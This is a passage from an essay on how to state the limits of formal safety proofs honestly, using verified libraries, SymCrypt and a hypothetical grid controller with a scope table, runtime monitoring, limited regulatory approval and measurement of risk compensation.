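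The size limit is easy to understand, but it matters less than the fact that each proof covers only a short test program that uses a software library in one particular way. In an example from Lim and colleagues, the test program opens some data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds, but if another program requests 40 bytes twice from data that are only 64 bytes long, the library reads 16 bytes beyond the end. Lim and colleagues warn that a "verified" label on such a library could create "a false sense of assurance". They have published test programs meant to cover every permitted use of 29 libraries, and have challenged others to complete the proofs.

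A grid proof could have the same gap. If it assumes the controller starts from a stable grid, it does not cover a restart after a blackout, even if demand stays within the stated range. A scope statement therefore has to describe how people may use the system as well as the conditions around it.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* likewise lists what its SymCrypt proofs take on trust: the compiler, the tools that translate the code for the proof checker, the descriptions of special processor instructions, and the formal versions of the published standards. The proofs also assume that other programs call the verified code correctly.

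The paper excludes side channels from the proof. These are clues, such as how long a calculation takes, from which an attacker may work out a secret. The programmers tried to write code whose timing reveals nothing, but the proof shows only that the code computes the right answers. The paper adds that SymCrypt relies on separate tests for leaks, which provide informal protection on one family of processors. Including this information is more useful than stating the exclusion alone because readers learn what, if anything, protects them from the excluded hazard.

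Both lists are written for engineers, and neither gives the probability that it contains an error. A manager deciding where to install a grid controller would need that probability explained in terms a non-specialist can follow.

### Rewriting the claim about the grid controller

Suppose the company's brochure says: "Our controller is provably safe." The proof in the running example supports a narrower statement, which could look like this (the details are invented):

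| Part of the statement | Text |
|---|---|
| Property | In any hour, the controller overloads line 12 with probability at most one in a million. |
| Model | The power-flow equations for the regional grid as it stood on 1 November 2026. |
| Domain | Demand is between 2 and 6 gigawatts, all neighbouring lines are working, and the controller started from a stable grid. |
| Assumptions | Sensor errors stay below 1 per cent, instructions arrive within two seconds, and the line can carry its rated current. |
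| Chance that a condition fails | About one in a thousand per hour, or nine hours a year. Our engineers estimated this from three years of records. The proof does not limit the risk in those hours. |
| Excluded hazards | Voltage problems, overloads on other lines, physical damage, cyber-attacks and staff errors. Hazards outside the proof cause at least four fifths of the blackout risk. |
| Who checked it | A computer checked the proof. An outside firm that we paid reviewed the model and the property. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the estimate of nine hours. |
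| When it stops being valid | After any change to the controller, the grid or the line's rating, after a month with more than three hours outside the conditions, or on 1 November 2027. |

The nine-hour estimate is the most important and least certain entry. On its own, a rate of one in a million per hour means about one overload in 114 years of continuous use. If one failed condition in a thousand leads to an overload, the total rate doubles to about one in 57 years. If every failed condition led to an overload, the line would be overloaded for about nine hours a year, which is the e + q bound expressed in hours per year.

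The limit of three hours a month lets the company notice if its estimate was too low. At one failure per thousand hours, more than three failures in a month should happen by chance less than once in a hundred months. Storms would make failures exceed the limit more often, because they cause several bad hours in a row, but a review after a bad storm would still be worthwhile.

Few people outside the company will read eight rows, so the brochure needs a short version: "In the stated conditions, this controller should overload line 12 less than once a century. The proof does not cover voltage problems or faults on other lines, and most of the blackout risk comes from hazards outside the proof." This version names the main exclusions, so readers don't have to infer them. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that people trusted a label more when it came with a brief account of how the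 protection worked, so a company need not lose customers by listing exclusions.

Different readers may still need different versions. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) offers separate wordings for two audiences with different technical backgrounds, and notes that distinctions a lay reader can ignore may matter to a regulator. The grid statement is untested, and the privacy studies recruited members of the public online, so they don't show how well regulators, managers or control-room staff would understand it. A company could easily check by giving each group the statement and a few true-or-false questions, such as "The grid could black out while all the proof's conditions hold", which is true.

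### Monitoring the domain

Other measures work even if nobody reads the statement carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that hands control to a backup when conditions no longer fit the proof. The monitor would also keep a log, which provides evidence about q, the probability per hour that a condition fails. If n independent hours pass without a failure, q is no higher than about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that q is no higher than one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a failure.

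The same method could not practically establish the proved figure, because supporting one in a million per hour from experience alone would take three million hours without an overload, or more than 340 years on one line. The risk inside the domain is too small to measure, so a proof is useful there. A monitor is useful for finding out how often the grid leaves the domain, but it cannot count what it does not detect, such as a worn line or an error in the equations that both it and the proof use.

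No one has tested whether a monitor also keeps people from becoming careless. People can fool a monitor that tracks their own behavior, as Tesla drivers did when they learned to nudge the wheel. A monitor that tracks the grid is harder for staff to fool, though a manager tired of alarms could widen its limits.

### Approving a stated amount of use

Regulators usually ask whether a product is safe enough to use. They could instead approve only a specified use, such as running the controller on line 12 for one year, within the stated demand range and with no reduction in spare capacity or voltage studies. The company would need a new approval to install it elsewhere or cut a precaution. This would remove much of the company's freedom to compensate, which is one of the conditions on Hedlund's list.

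The limit on growth in exposure should be well below the break-even point, which is 25 per cent if the proof eliminates a fifth of the blackout risk. If the regulator allows growth of only 10 per cent, total risk will fall by 12 per cent (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), provided that the new use is no more dangerous than the old. If the new use is five times as dangerous, the same growth will raise total risk by a fifth, so the permit has to limit where and when the company uses the controller as well as how much.

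Aviation regulators approve twin-engined airliners for routes that stay within a stated flying time of a suitable airport, and have allowed longer times as engines proved reliable. This shows that regulators can run such a scheme, but it doesn't test whether the limits prevent risk compensation. Similar limits for AI systems with safety proofs are only a proposal, and strict ones would delay uses that would have been safe and worthwhile.

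### Recording exposure before and after a proof

With good records, a company can measure the offset directly:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ expected fall in harm)

The expected fall is what engineers predict if nobody changes how they use or supervise the system. The earlier figures were eleven overloads per million hours before the new controller and two after it. A single line would have an overload about once in ten years under the old controller, so engineers could learn almost nothing from its records. But a thousand similar lines would have about 96 overloads a year, and engineers would expect 18 with the new controller. If 44 occurred, the fall would be 52 instead of the expected 78, an offset of one third.

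To learn where the offset came from, researchers would also need to know how many hours each line ran, how close it was to its limit, and how often staff checked it. More hours near the limit would suggest heavier use, and fewer checks would suggest less care. They would need to count voltage incidents separately, because spillover would not show up in the overload count. The company should detect and record faults the same way throughout, to avoid the distortion that extra testing caused in the study of HIV drugs.

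This calculation measures the effect of the controller and its proof together. Comparing companies that receive the proof at different times would separate the two. Economists have tested that method on seat-belt laws, but it is untested on safety proofs. Companies would need to start keeping records at least a year before they receive the proof, because demand changes with the seasons and nobody can reconstruct later how often staff used to check a line.
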